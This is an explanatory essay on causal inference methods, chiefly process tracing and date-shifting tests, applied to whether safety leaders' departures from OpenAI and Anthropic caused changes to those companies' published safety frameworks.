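# Did the Departure Cause the Policy Change? Process Tracing and Few-Case Causal Inference Applied to Safety Staff and Safety Frameworks at AI Companies

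## What are the events, and what is process tracing?

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused a particular event from evidence about the steps that led up to it. Political scientists and historians use it to study revolutions, wars and elections, where there are few events to compare and nobody can rerun any of them. The same difficulties arise in judging whether a safety leader's departure from an AI company caused the company to change its safety policy. The companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people to lead their safety work, and several publish policies on what they will do as their systems become more dangerous. Sometimes a safety leader leaves, the company rewrites its policy within months, and commentators link the two.

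A news article from August 2026 shows how such links can form. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. The Next Web put the two events side by side and then added that the sequence "does not prove the two are connected". The same caution applies when the later event is a policy change rather than a slowdown. If the reported disbanding did cause the slowdown, OpenAI became more careful because it had broken up the team that was supposed to make it careful, which is possible but probably not what most readers inferred from the timing.

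Inferring that one event caused another merely because it came first is a mistake logicians call *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this." The order of events is still relevant evidence, because a cause has to precede its effect.

A *departure* is a safety leader's resignation, dismissal or move to another post, or the breakup of that leader's team. A *revision* is a new version of a company's safety policy that changes the company's commitments. A *departure-revision pair* is one of each at the same company, close enough in time for someone to suggest a causal link. The pairs of interest involve the policy that OpenAI issued in April 2025, the one that Anthropic issued in February 2026, and OpenAI's announcement of 18 August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the announcement the same day.

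### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. These frameworks center on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

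Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish similar documents, and OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. A new law could now also prompt a company to change its text, regardless of who has left.

OpenAI issued a beta version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023. Under this version, OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously (OpenAI, 2023). The company would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. The Preparedness team was responsible for maintaining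 the framework, which is one reason a change in the team's leadership looks like a plausible cause of a change in the text.

Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reduced the four grades to two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other policies. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision on a model.

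Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was in Anthropic's words "a comprehensive rewrite". It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

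Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Anthropic has published nine numbered versions in under three years, counting those in the history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.1 made clarifications that Anthropic says did not significantly change the substance, so it would not count as a revision. Version 2.2 is harder to classify. Anthropic called it minor, and it amended only one footnote, but the amendment widened the class of insiders whom the required security measures did not have to stop. Anyone matching revisions with departures has to read the changes and decide which ones count, preferably before looking at who left when.

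### Why an experiment or a regression is unavailable

The cleanest way to learn whether departures change safety frameworks would be to take many AI companies, remove the safety leader from a random half, and compare the companies' frameworks a year later.

*Experimental reasoning in process tracing* (López and Bowers, 2025) retells a small experiment that shows what randomness contributes. Muriel Bristol, a colleague of the statistician Ronald Fisher, claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order, and asked her to pick out the four with milk first. She got them all right. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone who was only guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance, or 1.4%, of doing this. Fisher could calculate that figure because he knew the order was random. Safety leaders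 did not leave OpenAI at random, and their reasons for leaving may also have affected the framework.

López and Bowers, following the statistician Paul Holland, call the underlying difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let *T* = 1 if the leader leaves and *T* = 0 if the leader stays, and let *y* be the framework the company ends up with. The effect of the departure is the difference between *y* when *T* = 1 and *y* when *T* = 0, for the same company at the same moment. Only one of these two outcomes ever occurs. López and Bowers use the French Revolution as an example. To know for certain whether publishing the royal accounts in 1781 helped cause it, one would have to observe a second France in which the accounts stayed secret. An experiment with many participants avoids the problem by comparing group averages, but this still leaves open what the effect was in any single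 case.

Regression, the standard statistical tool where experiments are impossible, would compare companies that lost a safety leader with companies that did not, while adjusting for other differences between them. It needs many more cases than exist, because only a handful of companies publish frameworks and each has made only a few substantive revisions. With more candidate causes than revisions, a regression could be made to support almost any explanation. It also relies on unit homogeneity, roughly the assumption that the same cause would have the same effect in every case. That is hard to believe here, because one safety leader may have drafted the whole framework and another may have had no part in it.

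### Process tracing

Process tracing looks for evidence within a case, which is useful here because there is no second OpenAI to compare with the first. Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), now a common reference for the method, defines a case as "an instance of a class of events". The French Revolution is a case of a revolution, and Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, with the departures around it, is a case of a departure-revision pair. An *observation* is a piece of data about a case. For France, López and Bowers give the examples of a speech by Robespierre or the accounts of 1781. For an AI company, it might be a dated draft, the minutes of a meeting, a message between executives or a former employee's testimony. One case can supply many observations, so a study of a single case can still have plenty of evidence.

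Evidence like this, from inside the period, place and subject of the case, is called *within-case evidence*. Process tracing means using within-case evidence about sequences and intermediate steps to develop or test explanations of how the outcome came about.

Bennett and Checkel borrow an example from earlier work by Bennett and the political scientist Alexander George. Fifty dominoes that were standing on a table are now lying flat. The first may have knocked over the rest, someone may have bumped the table, or the wind may have blown them down. The first and last dominoes look the same in each case, so the investigator has to ask about what lay between them, such as whether anyone heard the dominoes fall in succession and which way they point. Commentary on a departure-revision pair usually covers the two events but little of what happened between them.

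Some evidence about the steps between cause and outcome plays no causal role itself. Bennett and Checkel compare it to the dye doctors inject before a scan, which shows how the blood is flowing without altering the flow. Suppose that a week after a safety leader resigned, an executive wrote to a colleague that the way was now clear for the new policy. Even if the message had no influence on the policy, it would be about the best evidence one could hope for.

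A study of the American presidential election of 2000 shows the method at work against a regression. The philosopher Clarke, in *Process Tracing*, a handbook chapter, reconstructs it in detail. Ten counties in the west of Florida lie in a later time zone than the rest of the state, and their polls were still open when television networks announced, at 8:48 p.m. Eastern time, that Al Gore had won Florida. These were strongly pro-Bush counties. Using a regression, John Lott estimated that the premature call had cost George W. Bush between 7,500 and 37,500 votes. Henry Brady followed the steps by which an announcement could have kept a voter at home:

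- About 379,000 people in those counties intended to vote.
- At most 4,200 of them had not yet done so when the call came, 12 minutes before closing.
- At most 840 of those would have heard it, judging by the usual reach of the media.
- At most 560 of the 840 were Bush supporters.
- At most 56 of the 560 would have given up on voting because of it.

Brady's upper limit was therefore 56 votes, less than a hundredth of Lott's lowest figure. Clarke has reservations about the comparison because Lott seems to have included the effect of an earlier false report that all the state's polls had closed, and because Brady had to assume that Floridians voted at about the same times of day as in 1996. Still, anyone who doubts the result can say which step they doubt and look for better evidence on it. The example also shows that process tracing can use numbers.

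The same approach works for a departure. A leader's departure can change a framework only through some route, such as an objection that nobody raises any more, or a draft or vote that passes to someone else. If the records show that the leader had no part in the framework before leaving, that rules out most of these routes, even if the framework changed soon after the departure.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) adds that process tracing requires description, a step that is easy to skip. Investigators need "good snapshots at a series of specific moments" before they can analyse change. For a safety framework, that means establishing what the company was committed to before and after the revision, and who held which post at each point. Much of the disagreement over whether a departure weakened a framework may turn out to be about whether the framework became weaker at all.

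An old objection to process tracing is that it has no natural end, since there are always smaller steps between any two steps, down to the neurons of the people in the room. Bennett and Checkel accept that its explanations are always provisional, but reply that an investigator needs only enough detail to judge one explanation more likely than its rivals. Investigators can often stop well before the finest level. In a company, a single dated draft might be enough.

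### Where the method came from, and its different uses

Bennett and Checkel trace this kind of reasoning back at least to Thucydides. Cognitive psychologists in the United States coined the term "process tracing" around 1970 for techniques that follow the intermediate steps of a person's thinking, and George adopted the term in 1979 for the study of historical cases. In a 1997 methods guide, Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how much it helps or hurts an explanation, and the four tests that resulted are still the core of the method. George and Bennett gave the method a full treatment in 2005. Collier wrote his 2011 article partly because he thought scholars invoked process tracing far more often than they applied it rigorously, and four years later Bennett and Checkel complained that it had become a buzzword.

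Researchers use process tracing for different purposes. In theory-testing, they start with a general claim, such as that companies loosen their safety frameworks after safety leaders leave, work out what steps the claim implies, and check whether those steps occurred in a particular case. In theory-building, they study a case without a settled explanation and look for one that might apply to other cases. What Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen call outcome-explaining process tracing combines both kinds of reasoning to explain one event, whether or not the explanation applies to anything else.

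Questions about a named person and a named policy are of this last kind. Commentators usually supply some explanations in advance, and the evidence may suggest others. An investigator who finds a new explanation in the documents can test it on the same case, but only with different evidence that is independent of the evidence that suggested it. Otherwise the explanation would pass the test automatically.

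Clarke also distinguishes studies that trace a chain of causes to learn about the chain itself from studies that trace it to find out whether its beginning caused its end. He argues that methodologists have said little about how the first kind of study establishes each link, since "A caused B" faces the fundamental problem of causal inference just as "A caused E" does. In the second kind, researchers can use whatever technique suits a given link, as Brady did with figures on voting times and media audiences. An inquiry into a departure-revision pair is of the second kind. The question is whether the company would have adopted the same commitments at about the same time had the leader stayed, and how far the evidence from inside the company supports an answer.

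## What could "the departure caused the revision" mean?

Someone who claims that a departure caused a revision may mean that, without the departure, the company would have left its commitments alone, changed them later, or changed them differently. Evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

Suppose a company's safety leader resigns in March and the company publishes a looser safety framework in June, but its lawyers had warned in January that a new law required an updated text by July. The warning counts against the claim that the departure caused the company to revise the framework, and against the claim that it made the revision happen much earlier. It doesn't count against the claim that the departure changed the framework's content, because the leader might have defended a commitment that the successor dropped.

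Now suppose there was no such law, and the company had scheduled the revision for December. In April an executive moves it to June because the leader is no longer there to argue. That supports the claim about timing. But if the December draft and the June text have the same wording, the departure did not change the content.

The claim that the company would have changed nothing without the departure needs a time limit. Anthropic, for example, updates its policy so often that it would probably have issued some new version regardless of who left. The claim should name a commitment and a period, for example that the company would still have had a particular pause commitment a year later if the leader had stayed. Even if the company would have kept its old framework, and so had different commitments, the departure need not have shaped any clause of the new one. The leader may simply have refused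 to reopen the document.

Most commentators probably care most about content, since few people would mind if a resignation had brought an identical text forward by a month. Whether a departure changed the content can also have a different answer for each clause. For example, a departure could have led OpenAI to drop persuasion from its framework in April 2025 but had nothing to do with the simpler risk grades in the same version. Wang (2026) uses a study by the sociologist Vesla Weaver to illustrate how the features of an outcome can help an investigator judge what caused it. Safety frameworks suit this approach because an investigator can compare the text line by line with earlier drafts and with what each person argued for. However, a match between a clause and one person's known views is weak evidence if half the company shared them.

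### Six explanations

A list of rival explanations is of little use until someone works out how each would have operated. In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's book, Checkel makes this complaint about Séverine Autesserre's study of failed peacebuilding in the Congo. He credits her with considering other explanations, but says she should also have worked out the steps each one implied and looked for them at key points in the process. For a departure and a policy revision, each explanation implies the following steps.

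- Removed opposition: someone at the company proposes a change. The safety leader objects, and the objection delays or blocks the change. The leader goes. The successor does not object, and the company adopts the change.
- Protest: executives propose a change, and the leader argues against it. The leader loses the argument, or expects to lose it, and resigns. The company then publishes the change.
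- Common cause: a competitor releases a stronger model, say, or the chief executive reorganises the company. Executives respond by rewriting the framework. By a separate route, the same event leads them to move the leader, or leads the leader to quit.
- New author: the company hires or promotes someone who wants a different framework. That person drafts one and persuades the executives to adopt it.
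- Handover: executives ask the leader to revise the framework. The leader drafts the revision, the executives approve it, and the leader, having finished the job, takes another post. The company publishes the text around the time of the move.
- Coincidence: the leader leaves for reasons that have nothing to do with the framework, such as an illness in the family. Colleagues revise the framework for reasons that have nothing to do with the leader, and the two dates happen to fall close together.

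Removed opposition is the only possibility in which the departure is always a cause of the revision. It can support any of the three claims, depending on how firmly the leader opposed the change. If the leader was blocking the change, the departure allowed it to happen. If the leader was delaying it, the departure affected its timing, and if the leader was bargaining over it, the departure affected its wording.

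In a protest or a handover, the departure is an effect of the revision process. A protesting leader reacts to the decision to revise the framework, or to the prospect of it, which may be months before the revision is published. In a handover, finishing the draft frees the leader to move. A protest resignation can still be a useful warning that a company is about to loosen its framework, just as a falling barometer is a useful warning of a storm.

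If the departure and the revision had a common cause, or merely coincided, the departure was neither a cause nor an effect of the revision. If a new author was behind the revision, the departure was an indirect cause if that person gained control of the framework because the leader's post fell vacant, but it made no difference if the company would have brought them in anyway.

These labels only partly describe the leader's reasons for leaving. Removed opposition is compatible with any reason, including dismissal. If executives dismissed a leader to get a change through, their wish for the change caused the departure, and the departure then caused the revision. Showing that the company already wanted the change therefore does not show that the departure was only an effect of that wish.

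### Which explanations can both be true

Evidence for one of the six does not necessarily count against the other five. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, although existing approaches to process tracing give explicit guidance only for that kind. She reexamined Kenneth Schultz's analysis of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence could lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she accounted for how the explanations were related.

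Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, a set of student exercises, defines three of these relations, drawing on an earlier version of Zaks's work. Two explanations are *mutually exclusive* if accepting one means rejecting the other. They are *coincident* if each contributes to the outcome independently, in which case confirming one does not test the other. They are *congruent* if they interact to produce the outcome, and a test that supports one may again do little to weaken the other. In a note added in 2019 to his main article on the method, Collier lists a fourth relation, *inclusive*, without defining it. Presumably it means that one explanation contains the other. Zaks's term "coincident" is confusing here because coincident explanations both describe real causes, whereas the explanation called coincidence means that the departure and the revision had no causal connection.

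One of Collier's exercises asks students to sort explanations in this way for a study by Nina Tannenwald. She argued that an ethical taboo helped keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the first Gulf War. A rival explanation is that the American military was poorly prepared to use them on a battlefield. Tannenwald raised the possibility that the taboo and its rivals influenced each other. Officials who regard a weapon as unthinkable may not prepare to use it, and a lack of preparation makes it easier to keep seeing it that way. Evidence of poor preparation would then do little to refute her explanation.

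For the six explanations of a departure-revision pair, the answer to whether two can both be true is usually yes:

| | Protest | Common cause | New author | Handover | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed opposition | Yes, if the change was still open when the leader left | Yes | Yes | Only for different clauses | No |
| Protest | | Yes | Yes | Only for different clauses | No |
| Common cause | | | Yes | Yes | No |
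| New author | | | | Yes, if the two shared the drafting | Yes, if the new author did not need the vacancy |
| Handover | | | | | No |

The removed-opposition and new-author explanations are a natural congruent pair. For example, a new head of safety writes a looser framework, and it is adopted because the old head is no longer there to oppose it. Neither factor would have been enough alone. Proof that the new head wrote every word would therefore not rule out removed opposition.

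Protest explains why the leader left, and a new author explains why the text changed, so both explanations can hold in the same case. For example, a recruit may write a framework that the existing leader resigns over.

The removed-opposition and protest readings are harder to combine. If the executives had already settled every clause, the leader's resignation removed no obstacle, and only the protest reading can be right. But a leader who expects to lose may resign while the matter is still open, and the change may then go through faster or go further than it otherwise would have. In that case the resignation was a protest that also helped the change. Much therefore depends on the decision date, the date the company settled the revision's content.

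How the common-cause and new-author explanations relate depends on the facts of the case. If a reorganisation moved the old leader out and brought the new author in, the new author is one step in the common-cause chain, which fits the inclusive relation. If instead the new author had already campaigned for the change for a year when an incident at the company pushed the old leader out and gave executives a separate reason to adopt the change, the two explanations are coincident. Collier warns that how investigators classify a pair depends on their assumptions and background knowledge. He thinks process tracers have some advantage over statisticians here because they know their cases closely.

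If the timing was a coincidence, the two events were unconnected, which rules out four of the other five possibilities. The remaining one, that a new author drove the revision, could still be true if that person would have arrived whether or not anyone left. So confirming that a recruit drove the revision doesn't settle whether the departure mattered. Depending on how the recruit got the job, the departure may have had nothing to do with it.

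Adding "only" to compatible explanations makes them mutually exclusive. A company that attributes its new framework to competition has not denied that a departure mattered, unless it attributes the framework to competition alone. An investigator who needs mutually exclusive explanations, for example to calculate how strongly the evidence supports each one, can treat a combination such as "removed opposition together with a new author" as a separate explanation.

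Removed opposition and common cause are often the hardest pair to tell apart. Waldner (2014), in *What makes process tracing good?*, a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's book, describes the same difficulty in Elisabeth Wood's study of how El Salvador became a democracy. Wood argued that an insurgency damaged the plantation economy, that wealthy families moved their money into businesses that did not depend on repressing labour, and that these families then had less reason to oppose democracy. On this account, the insurgency led to democracy through the economic change. On a rival account, the insurgency caused both the economic change and democracy, but the economic change did not contribute to democracy. Both accounts include the same three events, possibly in the same order.

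The same two accounts fit a company that reorganises, loses a safety leader, and then revises its framework. The reorganisation may have changed the framework through the departure, or the departure may have been a side effect of the reorganisation. Waldner thinks only careful process tracing could separate Wood's two accounts, and he asks how careful it has to be.

### How much of a chain needs evidence

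Waldner proposes a "completeness standard." The investigator first draws the explanation as a chain of steps, each leading to the next, that must together be sufficient to produce the outcome. The investigator then identifies the actual events that correspond to each step and gives grounds for believing that each set of events produced the next in the way the explanation claims. Finally, the investigator must eliminate rival explanations, either by testing them directly or by showing that they cannot meet the same requirements.

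Drawing the chain can expose a gap before anyone looks for evidence. In the removed-opposition chain, the successor's silence leads to the change only if the executives still want it and nobody else who could stop it objects. If several safety leaders review such decisions, one person's departure might remove only one objection out of four. The chain then needs another step, in which the remaining reviewers agree or the executives overrule them.

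Waldner builds on Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's 2005 rule that an explanation must predict every intervening step in a case, or the investigator must amend it. Suppose the records show that executives proposed a change, the leader left, the successor kept quiet and the company adopted the change, but also that the leader had supported it all along. The first four facts fit the explanation that the departure removed opposition to the change, but the leader's support shows that this explanation is wrong.

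Missing records are a different problem from contrary ones, and Waldner's examples show how common they are. In Gerard Alexander's study of democracy in Spain, newspapers and party archives document that conservatives feared a revolution in the 1930s and turned against democracy in 1936, and that by the late 1970s they had lost that fear and accepted democracy. But Alexander declined to explain why the left had become more moderate, so Waldner cannot rule out an earlier factor that changed both the conservatives' fears and the fate of democracy. Wood's account has seven steps and takes up three chapters, with data on the economy and interviews with members of the elite. But for the step where the elite's new economic interests are supposed to change its politics, Wood relies heavily on the example of one coffee grower, Alfredo Cristiani, and the evidence does not show that his political views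 changed after his interests did.

Waldner regards both books as models of the method despite these gaps. If scholars with archives and years to work cannot document every link, press reports and a company's blog posts will very rarely be enough to meet the completeness standard for a claim that a departure caused a revision.

In another chapter of the same book, Frank Schimmelfennig recommends that investigators test only the links on which the rival explanations differ. The removed-opposition and protest explanations both begin with a proposed change and a leader who objects, and both include the leader's exit. They differ on whether the change was still undecided when the leader left. An investigator with limited time should therefore look for the decision date first.

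Schimmelfennig acknowledges that this efficiency has drawbacks. Investigators may accept an explanation because it does better than its rivals early on, even though it would have failed at a later link that nobody tested because nobody disputed it. The approach also makes investigators less likely to discover an explanation that was not on their list. Suppose everyone assumes that the departed leader opposed the new framework and argues only about when the executives approved it. Nobody checks who drafted it. If the leader did, the explanation is handover, but the investigator has compared only removed opposition and protest. Schimmelfennig's approach still seems the better place to start when evidence is scarce, provided the investigator checks the undisputed links before announcing a result.

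The objection that links can be subdivided without end is a bigger problem for Waldner than for Bennett and Checkel, because he asks for every link and they ask only for enough detail to choose between rival explanations. But his chain also determines when to stop, since the tracing is done once the investigator has evidence for each step and link in it and has dealt with the rivals. He claims only that believing the result is more reasonable than disbelieving it, and that new data or a better theory could overturn it.

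This moves some of the difficulty to drawing the chain. Someone could draw one with two steps, "the leader left" and "the company revised its framework", and have evidence for both on the day of publication. Waldner requires each step to be sufficient to produce the next, which rules that chain out, since companies lose safety leaders without rewriting anything. But sufficiency is a matter of judgement in a company where many things happen at once. A practical test is to divide a link whenever a rival explanation could fit inside it. The link between the leader's exit and the company adopting the change needs dividing, because a new author or a competitor's release could fit there. The link between an executive sending an approval email and a colleague reading it can stay whole, because no rival would fit.

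## How much does the order of events show by itself?

Of the six explanations, coincidence is the easiest to assess from outside a company. An investigator can work out how often a departure would fall shortly before a revision if the two were unrelated. If safety leaders leave often enough, most revisions will come shortly after a departure, whatever caused the revisions.

### The chance of a coincidental match

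Suppose departures occur independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year, and an investigator looks back over the *w* years before a revision. If that window is divided into *n* short slices, the chance that nobody leaves during a given slice is about 1 − *rw*/*n*, so the chance that nobody leaves during the whole window is about (1 − *rw*/*n*)^*n*. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−*rw*), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one departure in the window is 1 − e^(−*rw*).

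If departures happen at random, three a year on average, the chance that at least one falls in the three months before a given revision is 53%. For a six-month window it is 78%. If three revisions each followed a departure within three months, chance alone would produce that about 15% of the time (0.53 cubed). This differs from the probability that all three matches were coincidence, which also depends on how well the rival explanations predict the same matches.

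OpenAI's actual rate of safety departures depends on whom one counts. In July 2026 Gizmodo published a timeline of departures from OpenAI's safety leadership, "loosely defined", and warned that it might be missing some. It lists six since May 2024, counting each team's breakup and its leader's exit or move as one. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, dates seven exits and moves up to April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds several from the summer of 2026, and Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* adds one from September. Together with Gizmodo's entries, they make 14.

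| When | Departure | On Gizmodo's list |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, co-lead of the Superalignment team | No |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-lead of the Superalignment team | Yes |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness (moved) | No |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, alignment lead | No |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of AGI readiness | Yes |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, safety lead | No |
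| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of Preparedness (moved) | No |
| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, lead of safety research on mental health | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Joshua Achiam, head of Mission Alignment (team broken up, moved) | Yes |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | Yes |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Yes |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams | No |
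| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | No |
| September 2026 | David Robinson, a leader in safety systems | No |

Fourteen departures between mid-May 2024 and early October 2026 is 5.8 a year. Gizmodo's six, over the shorter period that its list covers, is 2.8 a year. The chance of a coincidental match is then:

| Departures a year | One revision, three-month window | One revision, six-month window | Two out of two, three months | Three out of three, three months |
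|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (Gizmodo's list) | 50% | 75% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 (round figure) | 53% | 78% | 28% | 15% |
| 5.8 (all 14) | 77% | 95% | 59% | 45% |

The column for two revisions fits OpenAI, whose revisions are the April 2025 framework and the August 2026 announcement. Anthropic's February 2026 revision needs a rate based on Anthropic's own departures, and there is no reason to expect that rate to equal OpenAI's.

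The rate of 5.8 a year is slightly too high, because the count starts on the day of a departure. Without the two resignations that began the count, the rate is five a year and the chance of a match within three months is 71%. At either rate, a revision at OpenAI would be more likely than not to follow a departure within six months.

### Departures come in clusters

The formula assumes that departures are independent, but OpenAI's are not. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike announced his resignation immediately after Sutskever's. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, gave his exit and the breakup of his team as reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. The exits of July and August 2026 came while OpenAI was replacing executives across the company ahead of a stock market listing.

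Clustering lowers the chance of a coincidental match, because several people who leave in the same month cover the same stretch of the calendar. Counting days instead of using the formula shows by how much. The period from 14 May 2024, when Leike resigned, to 7 October 2026 is 876 days. Some of the 14 departures have only approximate dates, so the count uses the middle of the month for most of those and the start of February for the Mission Alignment breakup. Sources disagree on when Vallone left. Gizmodo puts her exit a year after Brundage's, which would be October 2025, but *OpenAI再失一名元老*, a Chinese-language news report by 莊, puts it at the end of that year.

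With the October date, 73% of the days had a departure in the three months before them, compared with 66% with the December date and 77% from the formula. The longest run of days without a departure in the previous three months lasted from late June 2025 until Vallone left, so a framework published in August 2025 would not have closely followed any departure.

A cluster of departures can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Four people leaving in the five weeks before a revision count as one match between departures and a revision, not four. If a single reorganisation caused all four to leave, their departures amount to one event.

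### Shifting the dates

A date-shifting test, a kind of permutation test, does without the assumption of independence. It compares the real dates with what would have happened had the revisions fallen at other times. For OpenAI it would go like this:

1. Fix the period, the list of departures, the list of revisions and the length of the window before comparing any dates.
2. Count the revisions that follow a departure within the window. With three months, OpenAI scores two out of two.
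3. Leave the departures where they are and move both revisions one day later. Treat the period as a loop, so that a revision that passes the end comes back in at the beginning.
4. Count the matches again, and repeat until the revisions have been through every possible shift.
5. Find the share of shifts that score at least as high as the real dates. This share is the *p-value*.

Moving the revisions together keeps them 16 months apart, and leaving the departures in place preserves their clusters. With the 14 departures, both revisions follow a departure within three months in 35% of the 876 shifts if Vallone left at the end of December, and in 48% if she left in October. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 5%.

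Two out of two is the highest possible score, but at least a third of the shifts reach it, so no result could have produced a lower p-value. Fisher's tea test would have had the same problem if he had given Muriel Bristol four cups instead of eight. There are only six ways to choose two cups out of four, so she would have had a 17% chance of a perfect answer by guessing. When two-thirds of the days lie within three months after a departure, a company would need to issue eight revisions, all matched, before the p-value fell to about 4%, and companies do not make substantive revisions that often.

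A high p-value here is almost no evidence about whether the departures mattered, because the test would give one either way. A low p-value would count against coincidence, but not against a common cause, which would also bring departures and revisions together more often than random dates would. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive for the second time in less than two years. If such reorganisations tend to bring both exits and new policies, the dates will match even if no departure changed a framework.

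### Choices made after seeing the dates

Commentators skip step 1 of the test. They usually notice a match first and then, without meaning to mislead anyone, choose definitions that fit it. The pairs of events also attract attention partly because their dates are close.

The window is the easiest thing to adjust. Candela left the Preparedness job about 22 days before OpenAI published the new framework, and the press reported Bakalar's exit a week or so before the August 2026 announcement. Someone who already knew this could choose a 22-day window. At 5.8 departures a year, the chance of a match within 22 days is 30%, and the chance of two out of two is 9%. The chance that both match is 59% with a three-month window, so the same events look much more impressive with the shorter one. To correct for this, the investigator finds the shortest window that catches both revisions for every shift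 of the dates, then counts how many shifts need a window of 22 days or less.

The result depends even more on who counts as a leader. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. That is about 14 exits in roughly eight months, or 21 a year. If each of these exits counts as a safety departure, the chance that at least one fell in the three months before a given date is over 99%. Even among senior staff, some cases are debatable. Bakalar, for example, led ethics, which may or may not count as safety. Including the disputed breakup of the Preparedness team would raise the count from 14 to 15. The Next Web notes that both sides of that dispute agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for biological and cyber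 risks.

More revisions also mean more chances for one to follow a departure by coincidence. Even if only one safety leader left Anthropic a year, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the nine numbered versions of its policy followed a departure within three months, provided the nine windows did not overlap. Finding one match among the nine is therefore very weak evidence that a departure caused a revision. A strict definition of a revision, by contrast, would exclude OpenAI's August 2026 announcement until the new text it promised appears.

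Counting departures after a revision as well as before it widens a three-month window to six months and raises the chance of a match at OpenAI from 77% to 95%. Whether to count the later departures should depend on the explanation being tested. If the explanation is that the departure removed opposition to the change, the leader must have left first. A protest or a handover can involve a departure before or after publication, so testing for either requires the wider window, which makes any match less informative.

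The test can be run in at least 24 ways, because there are three possible windows, two lists of leaders, two definitions of a revision and the choice of whether to look on both sides. These versions overlap heavily, so they are not 24 independent chances of success, but reporting only the best result would probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### When was the revision decided?

All the figures above use publication dates, because companies make those dates public. A company may decide on a policy weeks or months before publishing it. A leader who leaves in between cannot have affected the decision by leaving, but outsiders see an exit followed by a new policy, just as they would if the exit had removed an opponent of the policy.

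This error is likely to be common. Suppose a company takes two months to publish a policy after settling its text. At three departures a year, there is a 39% chance that a safety leader leaves in that time. At 5.8 a year, the chance is 62%.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows why the order of public events may not match the order of decisions. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela "was really closely involved in preparing the successor" to the old framework. He changed jobs about three weeks before publication. If the content was settled by then, his move came after the decision, even though it precedes the revision on any public timeline. The spokesperson also said that the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee whose role the new text sets out, had been working under Agarwal for two months. If that is right, at least one part of the new arrangements predates Candela's move.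 It does not date the other changes, such as the removal of persuasion, which may have been decided at different times.

OpenAI published the framework shortly after Obsolete asked the company for comment on Candela's move. The two may be unrelated, but if the journalist's enquiry hurried the release, it partly explains why the framework came out so close to the move.

Departures can be hard to date too. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a paper on historical method, defines an event suitable for causal analysis as one with "a crisp beginning and end", which many resignations lack. Achiam announced on 8 July 2026 that he would leave on 24 July, according to 莊, and said he had been thinking about it for a long time. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, from February 2026, dated the breakup only to "recent weeks". Candela's move became public three weeks after it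 happened. An investigator who mixes announcement dates, last days and press report dates can get the order wrong for two events that happened close together.

Often the available documents can only narrow the decision date to a range. The decision was made no later than the new policy's publication, and no earlier than the last document that shows the old commitment in force or the matter still open. A departure before this range could have affected the decision, and one after it could not. If the departure falls within the range, the dates alone don't show which came first. The longer the range, the more a single dated draft could narrow it.

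### Leaving before an expected change

People also act on what they expect to happen. A safety leader who hears in January that executives want to drop a commitment may resign in February, before the executives decide in March and publish the revision in April. In that case, the expected revision caused the departure, even though the departure came first. The cause still comes before its effect, because the leader expected the revision before resigning.

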